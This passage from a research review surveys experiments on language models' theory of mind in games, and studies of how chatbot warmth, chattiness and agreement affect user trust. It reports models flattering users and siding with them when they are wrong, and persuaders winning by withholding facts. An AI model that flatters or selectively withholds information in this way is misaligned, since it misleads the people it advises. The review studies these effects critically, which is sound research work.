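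Models made different errors in the other conditions. When neither player knew the other's profession, models most often assumed their own associations would be obvious to everyone. When both players knew, models tended to make far-fetched connections between words or invent goals such as being original. In many games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly but still failed to match its partner.

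Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the other models is less certain than it looks, because it also wrote the ten scenarios and its high scores may partly reflect its own word associations. It also classified the errors in the models' reasoning, and the researchers did not formally check its labels against human ones.

No people played the game, which makes the "bicycle" condition especially hard to interpret. "Stitches" is the only word connected to two of the others, so two sensible strangers might settle on it instead. The researchers would have counted this as an accidental match. A low score in that condition could partly reflect disagreement with the researchers about which word stands out.

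### Opponents that adapt

Sohail and colleagues compared 251 people with 2,099 model agents, which were repeated runs of four models. The first of their two games was the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for how its own choices would change the employee's expectations.

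Players can approach this game at different depths. The shallowest approach ignores the employer and repeats whatever has paid off. A player who goes one level deeper estimates how likely the employer is to inspect, and updates that estimate after each round:

p′ = p + η(a − p)

Here p is the old estimate, p′ is the new one, and a is 1 if the employer inspected and 0 if not. The learning rate η determines how quickly the estimate changes. If p is 0.5 and η is 0.3, an inspection raises the estimate to 0.65. A player who reasons more deeply also considers how the employer will react to their own last choice. After working, this player expects the employer to inspect less, and so lowers the estimate.

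Nobody can see which approach a player is using, but each predicts a different pattern of choices. Sohail and colleagues fitted equations for each approach to the players' choices and compared how well the equations predicted those choices. They then simulated players who followed the best-fitting equations, to check whether the simulated players worked, switched and earned as much as the real ones.

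The deepest approach fitted both people and GPT-5 best. GPT-5's average payoff per round was 0.533 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to people's 0.545. The fit to GPT-5 was imperfect, since simulated GPT-5 players switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while the real ones did so in 53%.

The other models did much worse than people unless the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. With this prompt, GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 0.371 to 0.556, which matched people's average, and the deepest approach now fitted its choices best. DeepSeek's payoff rose from 0.359 to 0.502.

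Better reasoning about the opponent, to which Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains, can explain only part of them. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did not, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong more often than right. DeepSeek and Gemini still earned more with the prompt. Without it, DeepSeek had worked in only 1% of rounds, so at least some of its gain probably came from shirking less often.

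The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and it was the only player whose score rose as opponents reasoned more deeply. People's scores fell slightly against deeper opponents, and DeepSeek's fell much more. Telling DeepSeek to predict the opponent's move reduced this drop but did not change its overall score.

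According to the fitted equations, GPT-5 tended to reason one level deeper than each opponent, which is the best response. People did so reliably only against the simplest program. But players who more often adapted to the right level did not score significantly higher, so it's unclear how much of GPT-5's success came from judging its opponents' depth. The comparison was also uneven, because models saw a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people relied on memory and had three seconds to choose.

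### Winning without knowing what the opponent believes

Quite different calculations inside a model could produce choices that fit the same equation. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, avoided some of this uncertainty by using opponents whose beliefs they could look up. In their version of hide-and-seek, both players choose one of two options each round. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins one if they differ. The opponents were programs, and some kept an explicit estimate of what the model would do next, which the researchers could compare with the model's report of that estimate.

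GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model than GPT-5, was poor at inferring these estimates from earlier rounds. Its reports were typically off by about 16 percentage points (root mean squared error), compared with about 11 for always answering 50%. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief did not significantly improve its forecasts of the opponent's next move.

When the researchers told GPT-5.4 what the opponent believed, it made the best available choice in 96% of decisions, up from 67%, though this test covered only 54 decisions in each condition. GPT-5.4 also followed a program's rules for updating beliefs almost perfectly when it was given them. Since it could do the calculations and use the result, its difficulty was in inferring the opponent's belief from the opponent's moves.

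These results also show that a model can play better without tracking beliefs better. Xie and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recommended moves. It then played better against the kind of opponent it had trained on, but its reports of opponents' beliefs were still less accurate than a constant guess. GPT-5's success at rock-paper-scissors may similarly come partly from finding patterns in the opponent's moves.

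Asking models to predict their opponent's moves had mixed effects in hide-and-seek. Against the most sophisticated program in the main comparison, GPT-5.4 gained about 9 points per 50-round match as the hider when it first had to describe the opponent's strategy and predict its next move, but it did not clearly gain as the seeker. In a less controlled comparison, against a simple program that repeated winning moves and changed losing ones, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider when prompted for a prediction. Making a model predict a user's behavior could therefore backfire if the prediction is wrong and the model acts on it.

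### Planning what someone will believe

In the games described so far, models respond to beliefs that others already hold. Advice is usually meant to change a belief, so the adviser must work out what the other person would need to see or hear. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could change beliefs through actions alone.

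Suppose the goal is for Olivia to believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model can bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out, and then move the machine to the lobby. This is like the story of Maxi's chocolate, except that the model must arrange the events. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making one person believe that another is mistaken.

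Slater and colleagues gave 600 of these tasks to six models, and 40 people completed 15 each. GPT-5 solved about 80% and was the only model to do better than the people. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been met, and asked the models questions about what everyone believed. A model had to answer every question about a story correctly to pass. The table shows success rates for goals that involved a false belief, calculated from the published counts.

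| Model | Passed the question version | Passed the action version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

For three of these models, acting was far harder than answering questions, as critics of story tests would expect. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, so acting on a belief is not always harder than answering a question about it. On 74 tasks GPT-5 acted correctly but failed the matching questions, and on 62 it did the reverse. Slater and colleagues suggest that newer models may do better when they have to act because developers increasingly train them as agents. Acting may also be easier because the model can choose a simple plan, while a model answering questions has to follow whatever story it receives.

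Both people and models were better at producing true beliefs in others than false ones. Models' results varied more than people's between settings, such as a hotel and a wedding reception, although the underlying tasks were the same. A general method for planning beliefs should not depend much on the setting, so the models may have relied partly on associations with particular words.

### Asking before telling

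The coffee-machine tasks give the model all the relevant information, whereas an adviser usually has to ask for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game around this difference in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* They define "planning theory of mind" as using an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them.

In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target is a program that picks the proposal that best fits its values and the facts it has. It starts without four of the nine relevant facts. If the persuader reveals only a particular two of the missing facts, the target will pick the persuader's choice, but if the persuader reveals all four, it will pick a different proposal.

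In one round, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target prefers C. The target dislikes fast AI development and likes public trust. The persuader should say that A will slow development and C will speed it up. If the persuader adds that B will slow development and also increase public trust, the target will choose B instead.

When persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. When this information was hidden, people succeeded in 29%, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than a 10% benchmark for chance. The target would have answered truthfully if asked, but the models asked for everything they needed in at most 23% of games, compared with about 40% for people. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people revealed 0.5.

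o1-preview succeeded in 60% of games after seeing an example of a well-played one, and in 80% when it had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking and telling. These figures come from only 20 games each, but they suggest that the model could ask questions and use the answers when something in the task led it to. A developer might fix its failure to ask unprompted fairly easily. Until then, a chatbot with this fault could give a patient a confident and detailed reply without asking what they were already taking.

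Moore, Cooper and colleagues repeated the experiment with o3, a newer OpenAI reasoning model, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026). o3 succeeded in 65% of games when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but in only 6% when it could not. The researchers then replaced the target program with people, who either played a role with assigned values or gave their own opinions. o3 was at least as persuasive with these people as human persuaders were, even when it could not see the targets' knowledge or values. The samples were small, with as few as 18 games in one condition.

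o3 still asked few questions and gave many facts. Human targets made up for this by volunteering what they wanted, and they tolerated facts they did not need. In the role-playing version, they chose no worse than the program would have, so o3's success there did not depend on tricking them into bad choices.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade without the kind of planning that the original game requires. Its score against the program may instead have been low because o3 played as if its partner would cooperate, while the program revealed nothing unless asked. The researchers acknowledge that limited memory or general difficulty with planning could also have contributed. But their results still count against using persuasion as a test of theory of mind. A chatbot that convinces a patient may have understood them, or it may have supplied so many facts that some happened to work.

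### Beliefs that change during a conversation

People also change their minds as they talk, and an adviser may need to remember what they believed before. Suppose someone learns from a chatbot that their cold remedy contains the same painkiller as their headache tablets. They now know this, but may have been taking too much of the painkiller for days because of what they believed earlier.

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models keep track of both a speaker's earlier belief and the one that replaced it. They had a language model generate conversations in which one speaker changed their mind at a planned point. In one, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day, then learns that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. They asked the models what Alex believed before the change, what he believed after it, and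 when his belief changed.

Six models answered four-option questions like these from a set of 5,794. They averaged 63.9% accuracy on beliefs after the change and 67.5% on when the change happened, but only 27.7% on beliefs before it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The best of them, Llama 3.3-70B, scored 40.9% on earlier beliefs, while Llama 3.1-8B scored 12.1%, well below chance. In the Alex example, his new belief is one of the wrong options for the question about his earlier belief, so a model that always picked the latest belief would get that question wrong.

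Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they heard last. But no people took the test, so it is unclear how they would score. Language models also checked the questions and answers, so some errors may have survived. All six models tested were small or old by the standards of late 2026.

Larger models may well retain earlier beliefs better, particularly since the whole conversation is usually still in their context. However, Xie and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.4 keep running notes about an opponent did not consistently improve its forecasts. Notes do not help much if the conclusions recorded in them are wrong.

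### What games leave out

Games have fixed rules, which limit the beliefs that can matter. In the inspection game, an employee only needs to predict whether the employer will inspect. A patient might be wrong about the illness, the drug, the cost of an appointment or what a doctor said last year, and the chatbot has no set of rules for choosing which of these to ask about. The models that failed to question a target about three proposals had a much easier job than the chatbot, because their instructions already included what the target might care about.

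The model's partner in these games is often a program or another model. Slater and colleagues' characters go wherever the model sends them, and Moore and colleagues' program answers every question truthfully. Patients may volunteer more information than a program does, but they may also hide how much they drink, misremember a dose, or say they have understood when they haven't. In the Schelling task, each model plays with a copy of itself, so it can do well by assuming that its partner thinks as it does. The same assumption could mislead it badly about an eighty-year-old who has never heard of a virus.

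Winning can also require behaviour that would be harmful in an adviser. A player of rock-paper-scissors exploits the opponent's expectations, and a persuader in the policy game wins by withholding facts that would have led the target to a proposal it liked better. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model would use the same skill to explain a treatment in terms the patient understands or to sell the patient something they don't need.

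Nobody in these games is ill or distressed, and the human players could lose at most a small bonus. The games don't test whether a model can detect that a person is taking in little of what it tells them. A patient who has just received a diagnosis, for example, may absorb little and ask the same question three times. A good doctor notices this and stops adding information.

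## Experiments that vary a chatbot's warmth and measure trust

Users have to decide how far to trust a chatbot from its replies alone, because they can't see whether it has inferred what they believe. Researchers can therefore study trust by changing the replies, usually by adding instructions to the model's prompt, and then asking people how much they trust the chatbot.

Some experiments vary the chatbot's tone, some vary how conversational it is, and others vary whether it agrees with the user. A chatbot that tells a flu patient "Good thinking, antibiotics should have you back at work by Monday!" is friendly, chatty and agreeable at once.

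### Warmth and competence varied separately

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied a chatbot's warmth and competence independently. The 115 participants, whose average age was 21, came from a university's volunteer pool and the Los Angeles area. Each had 18 short interactions with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0, about biology, nineteenth-century American history, healthy living or relationships.

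For 58 of the participants, prompts set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to a minimal, medium or maximal level, giving nine combinations. The other 57 interacted with a chatbot that had nine combinations of cognitive and affective empathy. After two interactions with each combination, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on trust, human-likeness and other qualities. The table shows how much the ratings rose between the lowest and highest levels.

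| What the prompt raised | Trust | Human-likeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | 2.3 | no significant effect |
| Warmth | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Affective empathy | no significant effect | 0.5 |

Competence affected trust far more than warmth did. Going from the lowest to the highest level raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence by 3.0 points and of its warmth by 2.8, so stronger prompts for competence don't explain the difference in trust.

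However, more competent versions also seemed 0.9 points warmer, and warmer versions seemed 0.4 points more competent. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which covers nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people, similarly reports that people do not judge a machine's intelligence and morality independently.

A rough calculation can separate the two impressions. Suppose trust rises by w points for each point of perceived warmth, and by c points for each point of perceived competence. The published averages then give two equations, one for the competence prompts and one for the warmth prompts:

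0.86w + 2.97c = 2.31

2.83w + 0.40c = 0.60

The solution is w ≈ 0.11 and c ≈ 0.75. These figures suggest that about half of warmth's effect on trust came from making the chatbot seem more competent (0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30), and that friendliness in itself added only about 0.3 points. This assumes that trust depended only on how warm and how competent the chatbot seemed, which is surely too simple.

The result for cognitive empathy is weak evidence that people trust a chatbot that seems to understand them, because the prompts for cognitive empathy raised ratings of how well the chatbot understood the user by only 0.3 points, but raised ratings of its competence by 0.8.

 

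The prompt described cognitive empathy as understanding the user's perspective to achieve their goals, so the model may simply have given more useful answers. Prompts for affective empathy had a larger effect on how understanding the chatbot seemed (0.5 points) but did not significantly increase trust. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people trusted the chatbot because they felt understood. Experiments on mind attribution test this more directly.

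Almost all of warmth's effect came from raising it from minimal to medium. Going from medium to maximal added less than 0.1 points, which was not significant. Commercial chatbots are usually polite already, so making one friendlier might not raise trust much, but making it brusque might lower it.

Nobody graded the chatbot's answers, and the prompts defined competence partly as seeming confident, so participants may have been responding to better answers or only to more confident ones. Each participant also used all nine versions, which makes differences easier to notice than they are for someone who uses one chatbot. Trust was measured with a single question ("To what extent do you trust this AI?"), and a wrong answer about biology or history would have had little consequence for these young participants. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between personal and factual topics, but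 the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest difference.

### A conversational style and false health claims

People who are ill often can't tell a competent answer from one that only sounds competent. To study this problem, Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list of samples and received deliberate misinformation in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

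People who received the more conversational replies found them more credible, even when the information was blatantly wrong, according to a university account of the study, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule-of-thumb belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A chatty reply makes this belief less likely to come to mind, so the user has one less reason to doubt what the chatbot says. The belief would have protected people from the false claim that ginger cures cancer, even though a machine's ability to detect emotions has little bearing on whether that claim is true.

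The experiment also tested whether a chance to verify the answer would reduce misplaced trust. Participants saw one of four versions of the assistant:

- It offered no way to check the answer.
- It showed a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect.
- It had a button that people had to click to check the answer before they could continue.
- It had the same kind of button, but clicking was optional.

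Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who just saw the warning icon. People who clicked were also less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of participants clicked when it was optional.

Verification therefore looks like a partial remedy. More than half of the people who had a choice did not check, even though they knew they were testing a new product. The flu patient has less reason to be suspicious, and may stop noticing a button that appears under so many replies. People who chose to check may also have been more doubtful already, in which case the button only partly explains their lower trust. A compulsory check avoids this problem, but it would interrupt every conversation unless developers limited it to answers that could do serious harm.

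Lower trust was an improvement in this experiment only because every answer was false. The results do not show whether checking a true answer makes people trust it more. If checking makes people suspicious of everything, a patient could verify sound advice and still ignore it.

### Minor and life-threatening dilemmas

Liao and Sundar's participants chose from sample questions, so the false claims about serious illness did not concern their own health. Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao instead varied how serious the situation was in "Not warm or cold, but appropriate". Their experiment involved 447 people in China, mostly young, urban and well educated (Dolan, 2026, *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*).

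Participants first spent about six minutes discussing stress with a chatbot that was either empathetic and used emojis or formal and logical. They then read a moral dilemma in which people risked either death or nonfatal harm. The chatbot gave a scripted recommendation, either to accept a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or to refuse to cause any harm. Participants rated its trustworthiness on competence, benevolence and integrity, which closely match the dimensions in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust.

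When no lives were at risk, participants generally found the warm chatbot more trustworthy and credited it with more concern for others. When lives were at risk, they credited the formal chatbot with more moral feeling and more moral agency (the ability to make deliberate choices and answer for them), especially when it recommended accepting the smaller harm. Zhang concludes that people trust a chatbot whose manner suits the seriousness of the situation.

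The life-and-death cases provide weaker evidence about trust, because the ratings Dolan reports for them concern moral agency and emotion. A user could easily think a chatbot was capable of moral choices and still not trust it. Participants were also judging whether to sacrifice a stranger in a story, so the danger was fictional and fell on someone else, whereas the flu patient will have to take the drug.

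These results are hard to reconcile with the ginger claim experiment, where a personable style raised trust on a matter of life and death. The designs may explain part of the conflict. Zhang and Zhao made the chatbot either warm or competent, so their warm version was also less formal and less logical, whereas Liao and Sundar's chatty version could sound both friendly and well informed. If this difference matters, people facing a serious decision may object to warmth only when it seems to replace careful reasoning.

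### Agreeing with the user

Agreement can affect trust separately from tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with people who gave advice online, and found that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often. For posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where readers had judged the poster wrong.

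Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the forum's disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or took a more critical view.

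Agreement from the chatbot raised participants' trust in its capability and in its integrity by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 points on seven-point scales. It had a larger effect on their confidence that they had been right, which rose by 1.0 point among those who discussed a real quarrel and by 1.6 to 2.1 points among those who imagined a dispute. Agreement also made participants less willing to apologise or make amends.

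One of the experiments, with 804 people, also compared a warm, human-like tone with a neutral, machine-like one. Tone alone had no significant effect on trust or on how right people felt they were. This conflicts with the gains from warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment and from chattiness in Liao and Sundar's. People may rely on tone when they have little else to judge a reply by, as when it makes a claim about chemotherapy that few users can assess. In a quarrel, users can easily tell whether a reply supports them. No experiment has yet tested this by varying tone across both kinds of question.

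It's also unclear whether approval raised trust or disapproval lowered it, because Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of the user only with one that disapproved. They didn't include a neutral version because participants often read neutral replies as approval.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. For comparison, they gave a baseline version no special instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and two sycophantic versions to agree with users, one mildly and one strongly.

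Participants trusted the objective version about 0.5 points less than the baseline on a five-point scale, but did not trust either sycophantic version significantly more. This suggests that disagreement lowers trust, while extra agreement adds little to what people already expect. The baseline was itself fairly sycophantic, siding with users' stated views on 72 to 80% of questions in three standard tests, where 50% would be neutral. Its average trust rating of 4.3 out of 5 also left little room for improvement.

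Naveed and Fain call the result an accuracy-approval gap, because the version that people trusted less was the most accurate under pressure. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, and the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the strongly sycophantic version. All four versions scored 53 or 54% on a general knowledge test without pressure, so the instructions mainly affected how readily the model gave in.

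But participants never saw those tests. They discussed policy questions that have no agreed answer, so the experiment does not show that people prefer a chatbot that gives them wrong information. The objective version also lost more on respect (0.8 points) than on trust, though it was told to be respectful. Some of the distrust may therefore have come from how it disagreed, which a developer could perhaps improve without making it agree more.

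### Praise and agreement together

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested whether praise changes how people react to agreement. They had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots built on GPT-4o. All four opened with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. Two then moved to the participant's side, and two kept giving both sides. One chatbot in each pair praised the participant and the other stayed neutral.

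The researchers measured authenticity on a seven-point scale, using items such as whether the chatbot was "pretending something just to please its users" (scored in reverse).

| | Moved to the user's side | Kept giving both sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and the flattering one seem less authentic. Many people whose flattering chatbot agreed with them were sceptical of it, and one called it a "yes man". A participant whose neutral chatbot agreed took the agreement as a sign of having argued well, saying "I think I was making good points".

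Sun and Wang conclude that flattery combined with agreement reduces trust. Their evidence is indirect because it depends on a statistical model in which authenticity affects trust. In that model, praise changed the effect of agreement on trust in the chatbot's reliability by only about 0.16 points. Agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which raised the same kind of trust by about 0.25 points. A chatbot that both flattered and agreed may therefore have lost little trust overall, or even gained some. Participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81.

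Cheng and colleagues' much larger experiment partly supports the same pattern. Agreement raised trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.57 points less when the tone was warm. If their 0.61-point estimate of agreement's effect is for the neutral tone, as is usual in this kind of analysis, agreement barely raised trust in the warm chatbot's integrity. The interaction between agreement and warmth was only just statistically significant and did not appear for trust in the chatbot's capability.

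Together these results suggest that a sober tone can make agreement more convincing. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the agreeing chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and agreement had more influence on people who saw the adviser as objective. A chatbot that calmly tells the flu patient that antibiotics are a reasonable choice might mislead them more than one that congratulates them on the idea, so removing compliments from a sycophantic chatbot could make it more misleading.

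The two sets of experiments still give different results for what happens when a chatbot declines to take the user's side. Sun and Wang's praising chatbots seemed more authentic when they gave both sides, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that criticism reduced trust. One possible reason is that presenting the drawbacks of self-driving cars is much milder than telling someone that they treated a friend badly. Sun and Wang's agreeing chatbots also started from a balanced position, so participants could watch them change sides. A chatbot that agrees from the first message gives users less reason to be suspicious.

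### Stated trust, influence and correct advice

Stated trust did not always match how much a chatbot influenced people. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave everyone replies written by AI but told some participants that a person had written them. People who thought the reply came from a person rated their trust in its author's integrity 1.1 points higher, but the label made no significant difference to how far the reply changed participants' views of the dispute.

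In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) found that participants followed a chatbot's moral advice as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when the advice was attributed to a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome advice as an easy way out. If so, someone may follow a chatbot because they want the decision to be over, whatever they think of its warmth or competence.

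Trust can also differ with little difference in behaviour. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective version less than the baseline, but they changed their opinion in 36 to 39% of discussions whichever version they talked to. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the baseline, which might be a benefit if they had been too sure. In a second experiment, 198 other people wrote emails with feedback from the same four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

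The table compares the main experiments on what they varied, whether the advice was correct, and what they measured.

| Experiment | What varied | Was the advice correct? | Effect on stated trust | Other measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Warmth, competence, empathy | Not checked | Warmth +0.6, competence +2.3 (seven-point scale) | Ratings only |
| Liao and Sundar | Conversational style, ways to verify | Always false | Higher with a conversational style | Whether people checked |
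| Zhang and Zhao, as described by Dolan | Warm or competent style, seriousness | No agreed answer | Higher for the warm style in minor cases | Ratings only |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement, tone, supposed author | Agreement went against the forum's verdict in two experiments; no verdict in the third | Agreement +0.4 to +0.7 (seven-point scale) | Willingness to make amends, letters to the other person |
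| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy or agreement as the priority | No agreed answer | Objective version −0.5 against baseline (five-point scale) | Changes of opinion, quality of emails |
| Sun and Wang | Agreement, praise | No agreed answer | Indirect effects only | Changes of attitude |

The letters in Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closest to measuring behaviour. Participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. But the disputes were imaginary, and nobody sent the letters to a real person.

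None of the experiments measured how people responded to both correct and incorrect advice from both a warm and a plain version of a chatbot, so they can't show whether warmth makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. Because the experiments changed the chatbot's style through prompts or scripts, they also don't capture the accuracy a model can lose when developers train it to be warmer.

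Liao and Sundar's design could answer the question with a few additions. Half of the health answers could be true, and participants could choose between treatments after reading them. The researchers could then count how often people followed good and bad advice in each style, and test whether the verification button helped them reject false answers without also making them reject true ones.

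## Experiments on crediting a chatbot with a mind and feeling understood by it

Users might trust a chatbot because it seems to have a mind, or because it correctly works out what they think or feel. Either can happen without the other, since a chatbot that completely misreads a user can still seem to them to have feelings, and a user can feel well understood by a program they regard as a calculator. Kadambi and colleagues' experiment with cognitive empathy did not separate these two reasons for trust.

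### Seeing a mind in a chatbot

Early experiments tested whether making a system seem more human raised trust in it. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that replied either in text or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Speech made people see the system as more human-like and rate its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk, but only in one of the contexts tested. Speech may have made the system seem human-like and accurate for separate reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that people trusted the system because they saw a mind in it.

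Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, examined how trust in a chatbot relates to the particular mental states people attribute to it. In a preregistered study, 410 US adults rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and 20 other mental states. Ten of these, such as reasoning and memory, measured what the researchers call intelligence, and the other ten, such as fear and happiness, measured experience. Ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

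The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice and could change their answer. They thought the advice came from ChatGPT, but the researchers had taken it from people who did the task earlier. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants changed it 58% of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent followed its advice more, while those who credited it with more experience followed it less. With I for the intelligence rating and E for the experience rating, the fitted equation has this form:

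advice followed (%) = constant + 0.31 I − 1.04 E + 0.01 IE

The much larger figure for experience than for intelligence probably applies only to someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence near zero. At average ratings, each extra point in the intelligence rating goes with following about 0.4 percentage points more of the advice, and each extra point in the experience rating goes with following about 0.4 percentage points less. These slopes are rough because the last term is rounded and was not statistically significant.

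People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious followed advice very slightly less (r = −0.10). The data were about 50 times more likely under no correlation than under a positive one. But these people also said they trusted ChatGPT more in general (r = 0.25), so a questionnaire alone would have suggested that seeing consciousness in a chatbot makes people depend on it.

Participants' accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% before the advice to 63.1% after it. The averages suggest that advice contradicting a participant was right only about half the time. So people who saw ChatGPT as intelligent relied on it more without becoming noticeably more accurate.

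The study can't show that these beliefs caused people to follow the advice. Following the advice might have made ChatGPT seem more intelligent, although people who rated its intelligence after the task gave it almost the same score as those who rated it before. Other differences between people could also explain the results. For example, frequent users of companion apps such as Replika saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and followed less of its advice, so their habits or circumstances may account for part of the negative relation between seeing consciousness in ChatGPT and following its advice.

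Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the result could differ for personal matters. An ability to feel doesn't help a chatbot compare the populations of Colombia and Germany, but users might value it in a chatbot that advises them about a divorce.

### Changing beliefs about what a chatbot is

Allison Chen and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how models generate text, the tool video described what they are good for, and the companion video presented them as social partners with intentions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

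On a seven-point scale, the companion video raised ratings of both cognitive capacities (5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Of the four groups, people who watched the companion video trusted models' outputs least (4.31), and those who watched the tool video trusted them most (4.77). The tool video may have raised trust by describing useful tasks, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that seeming to have a mind lowers trust.

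Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to 604 other people and measured how much they relied on a fictitious model called Theta. Each participant answered eight hard factual questions with Theta's help. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for example by saying that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

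The companion video again raised mind attribution but had no significant effect on reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta in 74 to 77% of cases, whichever video they had watched.

This doesn't rule out the link between perceived intelligence and reliance that Colombatto and colleagues found. If that link is causal, the companion video's boost to cognitive ratings should raise reliance by only about four percentage points, which the experiment could easily have missed. A large effect looks unlikely, at least for factual questions with nothing at stake.

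The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who watched it agreed with 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all groups, and with 87% of its consistent ones. But Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, so noticing a contradiction didn't help people choose the right answer. In ordinary use a contradiction is probably better evidence of a mistake, so a reminder that a chatbot is a machine might help people notice when its medical advice contradicts itself.

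### Mutual theory of mind

In a conversation, each side forms a view of the other's mind, including what the other thinks of them, and revises it from the replies. Researchers call this mutual theory of mind. If the flu patient writes that they must be back at work by Monday and the chatbot's reply mentions Monday, the patient may conclude that it understands their situation and not mention the leftover antibiotics they have been taking. To catch the omission, the chatbot would have to infer that the patient thinks it already knows enough.

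*Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) uses short fictions to explore how such mutual modelling could go wrong. In one, an employee called Kelly asks a company's personnel bot for help with a request to join a programme called First Market Leverage. The bot passes Kelly to a second bot and then a third, which mistakes the initials FML for a request for leave and approves disability leave that Kelly never wanted. A security bot then orders Kelly out of the building. Kelly assumes that a single service remembers the conversation, but each bot has its own partial picture of Kelly. Because the story is invented, it is not evidence of how often this happens.

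Experiments on mutual theory of mind need to record who attributes a mind to whom. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, using 23,400 conversations in which language models played both the users and the assistants. They counted a user as attributing a mind to the assistant if, for example, the user asked what the assistant thought or confided in it.

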